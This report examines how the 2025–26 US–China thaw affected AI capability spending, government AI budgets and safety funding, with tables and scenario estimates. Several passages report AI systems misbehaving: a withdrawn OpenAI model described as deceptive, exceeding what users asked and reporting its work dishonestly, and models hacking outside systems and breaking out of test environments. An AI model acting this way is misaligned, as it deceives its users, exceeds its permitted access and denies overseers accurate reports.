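Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Six days earlier, the two governments had held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade, set up to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, and the truce runs until 10 January 2027.

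### What did not thaw

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies could get around the existing limits by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, where American chips were legal. The new rule brings the controls on remote access to advanced chips closer to those on shipping them, according to a press release from the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule covers sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

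The release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China's AI industry in the same month he was promoting the AI dialogue. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new restrictions would slow their growth in AI.

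On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to them through programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore still sell foreign customers access to a model that it runs in China.

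Some of the proposed limits would ban exports outright, covering the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The commerce ministry presented the revision as routine, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that it was not aimed at any country. Even if that is true, both governments still acted as though they worried about losing AI technology to each other.

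The presidents also disagreed about AI rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, which added to the strain. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) considered the thaw fragile.

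### Did company spending respond?

The four largest American spenders raised their spending guidance during the thaw. If capability spending depended strongly on the perceived threat from China, it should have fallen or at least grown more slowly. The table gives the midpoint of each company's range for 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Expected in January | Expected in October | Change |
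|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 140 (estimate) | 170 | +21% |
| Meta | 125 | 140 | +12% |
| Google | 180 | 200 | +11% |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +10% |
| All four | 645 | 730 | +13% |

The increase does not depend on Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, because the total still rose by about 11 percent without Microsoft. All of the increase in the total came by July, and the slight dip afterwards was due to Microsoft's late deliveries rather than the September summit.

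January 2026 is a poor starting point, however, because the truce was already three months old. A better comparison is between actual spending before and after the truce. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, which ended a month before the Busan meeting.

The 84 percent increase doesn't rule out some effect of the thaw, because nobody knows how fast spending would have grown without it. If the thaw lowered spending by a fraction x, spending would otherwise have grown by 1.84 / (1 − x) − 1. The table shows the implied growth for different values of x.

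| Reduction caused by the thaw | Growth there would have been without it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 3.5% | 91% |
| 10% | 104% |
| 20% | 130% |
| 30% | 163% |

The cross-country estimates suggested that a large thaw would have an effect of 3 or 4 percent, which would be impossible to detect here. An effect of 20 or 30 percent is hard to believe, because it would mean that without the thaw the companies would have increased spending by 130 percent or more in a year when suppliers were already struggling to deliver. So b, the response to a falling threat in the earlier equation, was probably small for these companies in the first year, though not necessarily zero.

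Shortages also make the test less sensitive. Suppose a company wants 100 servers but can get only 80. If a thaw leads it to want 90 instead, it will still buy 80, and its spending will not change. A drop in demand could therefore go unnoticed until supply caught up.

Long-term orders are another reason for caution, because much of what a company spends in any quarter pays for decisions it made long before. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its expected capital expenditure for the year, and to another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Plans for 2027 are more informative, since executives discussed them after a year of improving relations. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Executives who expected the thaw to last and cared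 mainly about China would presumably have been more cautious.

Part of the growth also reflects higher prices. Alibaba cited the rising cost of chip components as one reason for its increase, and memory prices rose while ByteDance was raising its budget. American companies buy memory in the same world market. Computing power therefore probably grew less than spending did, so spending growth may overstate how quickly capability work is expanding.

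The biggest limitation is that the thaw barely extended to AI. Tariffs fell and the presidents became friendlier, but American officials kept describing Chinese AI as a danger and restricting chips. An executive who followed the news in November 2026 could reasonably have concluded that trade relations had improved but the AI race was continuing. The companies' behaviour is therefore good evidence that friendlier summits do not reduce capability spending, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the perceived AI threat receded.

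Chinese companies did not slow down either. The combined capital expenditure of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent rose 105 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 88 percent for the three largest American cloud businesses, according to estimates by the investment bank Jefferies reported in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Figures for a single quarter can be misleading because companies buy chips in large batches. Over four quarters, capital expenditure by the Chinese cloud companies rose only 30 percent, compared with 76 percent for their American peers. Export controls could explain some of that gap, but Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks a shortage of finance will probably matter more in the long run.

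The thaw also did not reverse the move to Chinese chips. Washington was allowing H200 sales, but Bessent reported few orders, and 2027 budgets shifted away from Nvidia a year after Busan. Flynn and colleagues' model predicts that firms will keep the substitutes they developed in response to a danger even after it has passed. Here the danger had not passed, since Washington had just shown that it could tighten the rules again within days of a summit.

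Money may soon become a bigger constraint than politics for American companies too. The four largest spenders generated $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, in the year to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year earlier. In China, Alibaba and Tencent both had negative free cash flow in the second quarter, and Pei expects companies to reconsider their plans if AI sales stop growing. If companies cut spending in 2027 because they are short of cash, people could easily credit the thaw if relations are good at the time. People could make the same mistake about the slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September 2026, since safety concerns were one reason for them.

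### Did government AI budgets respond?

Government budgets should be more sensitive to rivalry, because agencies justify them by national need rather than profit. But American AI programmes gained money during the thaw. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, a few weeks after Busan. Scientific American reported that it had no defined budget at launch and described its purpose as promoting American dominance in AI. By July 2026 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The Energy Department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also requested new money for several AI supercomputers.

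The administration proposed deep cuts to most civilian science but protected AI. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would have cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion but spared AI, quantum computing and fusion, according to Research & Development World. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The request would have cut its laboratory budget from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, but it planned to protect its AI work, according to a presentation by NIST (2026).

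A rough comparison suggests that the thaw with China made little difference to the administration's budget requests for the National Science Foundation. The administration requested $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, during the tariff fight of spring 2025. For fiscal year 2027, after the truce, it requested about $4.0 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice the request.

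Defence spending also kept rising. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended what it called the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, about $92 billion above the administration's discretionary request. It listed China first among the adversaries that justified the money. The bill's drone funding includes an additional $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous systems group, which the committee wanted in the regular annual budget partly so that the programme would not depend on one-off payments.

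China was one of several reasons for the increase. American forces had been fighting Iran in 2026, and the committee wrote that military operations that year had exposed shortages of munitions. It also cited Russia and North Korea. A country with several adversaries can still have reasons to buy autonomous weapons after relations with one of them improve, much as the Pentagon found other uses for research after the Soviet Union collapsed.

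The evidence on government spending covers only one full budget cycle, and agencies started preparing their fiscal 2027 requests before or soon after the Busan truce. After Sputnik, the first budget the administration drew up in response contained the large increase, so a budget can react within about a year when leaders are alarmed. There was no equally quick fall after Busan. The fiscal 2028 requests, which agencies have been preparing since the Beijing summit, will be a better test.

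## Who pays for AI safety work, and what moves that money?

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all pay for AI safety work, but only philanthropists publish enough figures to estimate a total. They gave about $570 million in 2025 and will probably give at least twice as much in 2026. The increase came during the US-China thaw, but new donors and the rising value of AI companies explain it better than diplomacy does. Rivalry with China seems to have affected which safety work the US government pays for more than it affected total safety funding.

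### Philanthropic grants

The figures in this table are in millions of dollars and come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the donation platform Manifund updates regularly. Many are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | All catastrophic risks, not only AI |
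| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, including to other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | 100 | A plan for the whole year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first round |
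| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | An estimate |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The totals include some money twice because funders also give to each other. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By November, its public database listed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. The database left out $160 million for the organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Adding these gives a stricter count for 2026 of about $527 million, not $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it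 was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Those two changes lower the 2026 total to about $1.26 billion, which is still more than twice the 2025 total. Without Astralis, whose 2025 giving is unknown, it would still be about twice the 2025 total.

These funders pay mostly for independent research groups, training, policy research and attempts to start new organisations, all outside the AI companies. Grant sizes vary widely. BlueDot's 1,276 grants average about $7,000, which might pay for someone's first few weeks on a project. Philanthropists also pay for work that an AI company has little reason to support. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits on AI development, off-switches and laws making developers liable for harm. Astralis funds safety research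 and international cooperation in Asia, including China.

### Government institutes

Britain has the best-known government programme. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million (roughly $87 million) a year. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and pays for research. Its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists, so only part of that money is public.

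The United States announced its own institute in November 2023 and housed it at NIST. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal year 2024, about a ninth of the British figure. Other budgets also fund American safety research. AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and the National Science Foundation run with NIST's centre, pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI systems. Its latest awards last one year and are worth about $1.5 million each.

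China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes rather than a new agency, and it has not published a budget. Its members pay for salaries and computers from budgets that also cover other work, so any figure for Chinese safety spending would be a guess. The totals here therefore mainly cover the United States and Europe.

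### Company safety teams

No leading AI developer publishes a safety budget, and public promises are a poor guide to actual spending. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike also said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure more than fear of China.

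Multiplying staff by cost gives a rough range for safety spending, assuming that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have 100 to 300 people who work mainly on safety. If each person costs $1 million to $2 million a year, including pay, offices and a modest amount of computing, the three companies together would spend $0.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The true figure could lie outside this range, since both the headcounts and the costs are assumed. A similar calculation for 2023, with 25 to 95 safety staff at four companies, gave about $32 million.

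Safety teams at AI companies mostly work on their own companies' models. They train the models to follow instructions, look for ways people could misuse them, and monitor them once customers start using them. Some of this work also makes the models easier to sell.

### How small the safety share is

The table adds up the three kinds of funding for 2026, in billions of dollars. The upper figure for governments allows for university programmes such as AI Forge and for smaller institutes elsewhere.

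| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | 1.26 | 1.85 |
| Governments | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Three leading developers, with assumed staff numbers | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect about $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Safety spending equals about 0.2 to 0.5 percent of that figure alone.

The comparison is crude. The $730 billion includes some spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, which makes the safety share look too small, but it leaves out researchers' salaries and all spending by Chinese companies, which makes the share look too large.

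Computing power could matter more than either. If developers used 1 percent of that $730 billion of equipment for safety testing and research, that share would be worth $7.3 billion, almost twice the high estimate for everything else. The safety share is almost certainly small, but a company could double or halve that percentage without outsiders noticing, so they can't tell whether the share rose or fell during the thaw.

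### Did safety funding respond to the thaw?

The dated changes in safety work do not line up neatly with tension between the United States and China.

| Date | US-China relations | Change in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tense, with tighter chip controls two weeks earlier | Britain and the United States announce safety institutes |
| February and June 2025 | A growing trade war, then a pause | Both governments rename their institutes and stress security |
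| During 2026 | Easing | Philanthropic giving at least doubles |
| 28 September 2026 | Easing | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September 2026 | Easing | Six companies sign the White House accord |

Three of the five changes came during the thaw, so one could argue that easing tension helped safety. Philanthropy provides the best test because it has figures for several years. If the thaw released money for safety, giving should have grown faster after the October 2025 truce than before it.

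AI safety giving by the largest funder grew quickly even while US-China tension was high. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, by one count of its grants. In 2025 its main AI fund gave $324 million. The two counts use somewhat different definitions, but they imply that giving grew about sevenfold in two years, while Washington was restricting China's access to chips and then fighting a trade war. The $527 million identified for 2026 is only 29 percent more than the comparable 2025 figure of $409 million. Even if Coefficient reached $1 billion and spent all of it on AI, its giving would have grown no faster than before. Longview also more than doubled its AI safety giving in 2025, before the thaw could have had much effect.

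The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, then rose to $64 million in 2026. The 2026 increase came from a new donor, so it isn't evidence that the thaw made an existing donor more hopeful about China and willing to give more. Moskovitz, who had not contributed to the fund's earlier rounds, paid for $29 million of the 2026 main round. Tallinn paid for the other $34 million, about as much as the fund had recommended in the whole of 2025.

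Some funders shrank for reasons unrelated to great-power tension. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5 million to $6 million a year, recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026, partly because of difficulties inside its parent organisation. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. That fund made no new grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

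### Money from AI shares

Donors' wealth has a more obvious link to their giving. In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). All four are behind funders on Manifund's list. There is no public information on how much of those stakes they still hold or how much of their giving they finance by selling shares.

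*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, 1 percent of OpenAI would be worth $14 billion, more than seven times the highest estimate of philanthropic safety giving for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, depends directly on its stake in OpenAI.

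This makes safety funding partly a by-product of capability spending. Investors who expect AI companies to build and sell more powerful systems value those companies highly, and some of the resulting wealth goes to people who worry about those systems. Anything that lowered AI valuations, including an easing of tension that made governments less eager to buy AI, could reduce safety grants. The effect would take time, since foundations can spend from savings and often commit money for several years.

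It also creates a conflict of interest. A donor whose fortune depends on AI shares may be slow to fund campaigns that would hurt those shares, though Tallinn's support for speed limits suggests this is not always so. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it would by default donate its equity in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would not depend on those companies' success. This does not change Moskovitz's personal holdings.

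Rivalry could still have some effect on giving. A donor who fears a race may give more because a disaster seems more likely, or less because safety work seems hopeless. Easing tension could also make projects involving China more promising. Astralis, the funder closest to such work, had raised more than $60 million by August 2026, compared with about $30 million in its first 18 months. But it also funds a lot of work in Europe and does not publish how much goes to each region.

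### Failed tests, laws and customers

A failed safety test can stop a model's release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of a task and one of reporting honestly what it had done.

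OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Basu describes the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Another incident could have made it harder for the company to raise the $30 billion it was seeking.

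OpenAI decided on the delay three days after Xi left Washington, but its explanation was about the model, and Altman had criticised American rather than Chinese competitive pressure. The thaw could have made the delay easier if executives worried less about a Chinese model overtaking theirs. They did not say so, and a test result is enough to explain the delay.

OpenAI lost sales by cancelling a finished model, a cost that would not appear in any safety budget. But the company did not slow down for long. It announced several new products the day after the cancellation and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

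Legal duties probably raise safety spending too, though nobody has measured by how much. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The following month California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies need staff to do this work, but neither law sets a minimum safety budget or requires companies to disclose what they spend. The European law was passed well before the thaw, and neither law depends on relations with China.

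Customers' needs have also brought in money. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than half of the British institute's annual funding, although supplying the computing power costs Nvidia less than a customer would pay for it. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, and businesses will buy fewer if they can't trust the agents. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, has set up a $5 million fund for safety research. Commercial funders mostly choose problems that stop people from using AI today.

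### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, on 29 September 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

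- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

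The accord originally had no timetable. In December the companies agreed to dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of 2026 |
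| Appoint an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan and dates for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review progress | End of January 2027 |

These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and receive the first findings a year later. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

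Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although they attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Together they account for more than half of the four largest companies' expected capital expenditure in 2026, but much of their spending provides computing power for other developers, including some that signed.

The accord should still raise safety spending a little, because teams and auditors cost money. If each of the six companies spent an extra $20 million a year, the total would be $120 million, more than the British institute's annual funding but far less than 1 percent of what the companies spend on computing. Some of that spending would not be new, since developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams, and a company could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team.

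### Did the summit help produce the accord?

The best evidence that it did is a report in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) that the idea grew out of a conversation at the state dinner for Xi the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch. Politico confirmed the account with five people who knew about the meeting.

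The summit therefore provided the occasion for the conversation, but two Americans could have had it at a dinner in Washington. No account of the drafting mentions a request from China or an argument that better relations had made caution less risky. The summit and the accord are linked by a term rather than a policy. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", which also appears in the accord's title.

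Trump's words count against the thaw as a cause. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 26 September, just after the summit, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that people who wanted to slow AI meant to stop American progress. He added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He treated the lead as something to protect rather than as time for more testing. A fall in perceived threat may therefore do little for safety if the leader still cares about winning.

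Other causes fit the accord's content and timing better. Its wording about models that hack systems in unintended ways follows incidents at three of the signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. The government was also already discussing rules with the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, seven weeks before the summit, to try to end confusion about how it would regulate the most advanced models.

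The companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. Zuckerberg had lobbied against the May order on vetting models, and four months later he drafted an agreement with no penalties, though the text leaves room for later laws. Both he and Amodei, who wants slower development, called the accord "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks treated it as closer to complete, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could reduce long-run safety spending by replacing rules that would have required more.

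### What rivalry buys and what it crowds out

The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan promotes safety research but also removes rules that might require it. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), evaluations of foreign models, national security assessments and biosecurity. It also lists removing regulations and considering states' AI rules when awarding them federal money. The Biden administration also combined safety and competition. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* describes an order that made AI safety and security priorities, and its official title begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership".

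The history of the two institutes helps separate these effects. Both were founded in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when ministers and researchers were worried about what more powerful models might do. That worry mattered more than rivalry in the decision to found them. Britain even invited China to the Bletchley Park summit where it announced its institute.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Commerce Department told it to assess both American systems and those of adversaries. In September 2025 the center published tests of DeepSeek's models and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. The US government funded this safety testing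 partly because of its rivalry with China, though the tests also served to discourage people from buying a Chinese product.

China was only one reason for the change. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety", which it associated with censorship and regulation, and Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists as defunct. The British government had its own reasons, including wanting to attract AI companies. Neither government closed its institute, so the new emphasis may have protected the institutes' budgets by giving officials who did not care about "AI safety" a reason to keep funding them.

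Rivalry is most likely to increase funding for safety work that protects a country without slowing it down. An army needs its drones to hit the right target, and a laboratory that fears Chinese spies has reason to guard its models. Both sides of the AI Forge partnership can use research on controlling AI systems, since DARPA wants reliable military technology and universities want to understand the models. Even so, a hundred awards of $1.5 million would cost $150 million, about 2 percent of the $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them in the Senate committee's bill.

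Safety work that delays a model's release does worse. The draft order that Trump called off in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release, three times as long as the order he later signed allows, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump cited America's lead over China as his reason for dropping the draft, but the companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter review regardless of what China was doing.

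## What would a deeper thaw or a sharp escalation do to the balance?

If today's limited thaw continues, AI capability spending will probably be within a few percent of what it would have been otherwise. A deeper thaw could shift the balance much further toward safety, but only if it produced limits that companies had to obey. A crisis over Taiwan would make governments want more AI while cutting off many of the chips needed to build it.

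### Three cases over one to five years

In the shallow thaw, summits and trade truces continue, chip controls stay, and the AI dialogue goes on without limiting what either side builds. In the deep thaw, the United States and China agree to limit the most powerful AI and to let each other check compliance. In the escalation, a crisis over Taiwan disrupts chip shipments for months but stops short of war between the two powers.

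The table gives this report's own estimates, which are judgements rather than published forecasts. They compare the situation about three years into each case with what it would have been if tension had stayed at its mid-2025 level. The word in brackets shows the confidence in the direction of change, and all the sizes are rough.

| | Shallow thaw | Deep thaw | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability spending | Down 0–3% (medium) | Down 10–40% (medium) | Down 0–30% (low) |
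| Government AI budgets | Within 5% either way (medium) | Down 10–30% (low) | Up 30–100% (high) |
| Chip supply | China up 0–10%, US unchanged (low) | China up 10–40%, US unchanged (low) | Down 10–50% (high) |
| Company safety effort | Up 0–5% (low) | Up 20–100% (medium) | From 20% lower to 10% higher (low) |
| Government safety funding | Within 10% either way (low) | 2.5 to 6 times as high (medium) | Up 10–50%, mostly for security (medium) |
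| Joint safety work | Talks and an alert channel (high) | Inspections and shared research (medium) | Little beyond crisis messages (high) |

### How much would small changes matter?

Suppose capability spending is 100, of which 10 is rivalry-linked, and safety spending is 1. If a thaw cut the rivalry-linked part by 30 percent, capability spending would fall to 97. If safety spending also rose to 1.2, the ratio of safety to capability spending would go from 1:100 to about 1:81.

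A thaw might also reduce some of the other 90, for example if governments became less eager to approve data centres and investors lost enthusiasm. If half of that 90 fell by 10 percent, capability spending would drop by another 4.5, to 92.5, and the ratio would be about 1:77. The table shows other combinations.

| Assumption | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the thaw | 100 | 1.0 | 1:100 |
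| Rivalry-linked part falls 30% | 97 | 1.0 | 1:97 |
| Same, and safety rises 20% | 97 | 1.2 | 1:81 |
| Same, and half of the other 90 falls 10% | 92.5 | 1.2 | 1:77 |
| Rivalry-linked part is 30, not 10, and falls 30%; safety rises 20% | 91 | 1.2 | 1:76 |
| Rivalry-linked part is 10 and falls 30%; safety falls 20% | 97 | 0.8 | 1:121 |

The ratio depends most on the assumption about safety spending. Raising safety spending by a fifth moves the ratio from 1:97 to 1:81, while the wider fall in capability spending moves it only from 1:81 to 1:77. If safety spending fell by a fifth instead, perhaps because AI shares lost value and donors gave less, the ratio would be worse than before the thaw. If safety spending stayed the same, capability spending would have to fall by 19 for the ratio to reach 1:81, which is almost twice the entire rivalry-linked part.

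Safety spending affects the ratio this much because it is so small. The extra 0.2 is only one-fifteenth of the 3 that companies and governments stopped spending on capability. But those savings do not automatically go to safety, since a company that builds fewer data centres can pay its shareholders instead of hiring safety researchers.

The example also leaves out growth. The four largest American spenders recently raised their capital expenditure by 84 percent in a year, and at that pace they would make up a 3 percent cut in less than three weeks.

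### If the shallow thaw continues

The estimated effect on company spending is small because, as earlier sections showed, cross-country studies implied that a large thaw would lower private research by 3 or 4 percent, and the big American companies raised their budgets during the first year of the current thaw. The market research firm TrendForce expects spending by the largest cloud companies to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027, so any effect of diplomacy would be hard to see.

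Forecasts about US-China relations also point to continued spending. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short essays that appears to date from 2025, Ryan Hass predicts that neither country will gain a decisive edge and that leading laboratories in both will advance side by side. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Companies in such a close contest have reason to keep spending whether relations improve or worsen.

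Chip controls could tighten even while the thaw lasts. Washington announced its November 2026 limits on remote access to chips on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Many members of Congress want to go further. The House has passed its own bill on remote access, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China.

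The thaw also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and said that officials in Beijing blamed divisions within his administration for the latest curbs. Trump's term ends in January 2029, well within the five years considered here, and a company planning a data centre that will run for a decade can't count on his successor to share his attitude to China.

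Joint safety work would grow slowly. Bessent said the new dialogue would let the two governments share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could save each side some duplicated work, but it needs only a few officials and scientists. The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. If he is right, another year of shallow thaw might increase farm trade more than joint safety research.

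### Looser chip controls could raise Chinese spending

A thaw could increase capability spending in China while reducing it in the United States. Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can get, so limited supply holds down their spending. If Washington relaxed its export controls, a company that wanted 100 servers but could get only 60 might buy the other 40.

A thaw could raise Chinese spending by enough to offset a cut in American spending. The 13 listed Chinese technology companies expect to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If looser controls raised that by 20 percent, they would spend about $28 billion more. The four largest American companies expect to spend about $730 billion, so a 3 percent cut would reduce their spending by about $22 billion. In this example, combined spending would rise if the Chinese increase were more than about 16 percent.

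Chinese companies might not respond so strongly, because many are short of cash and Beijing wants them to buy domestic chips. In the Brookings collection, Hass argues that the American controls helped start a national campaign for self-reliance. He accepts that China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022 but thinks the controls made the effort larger and faster. By his reasoning, looser controls should slow the campaign. But for several years Beijing might fund the domestic chip industry while Chinese companies bought more from Nvidia.

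### If a crisis over Taiwan cuts off chips

An escalation would increase demand for AI while reducing the supply of chips needed to meet it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a handful of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. The most important factories are in Taiwan, and a blockade, or even insurers' refusal to cover ships, could stop deliveries to American companies.

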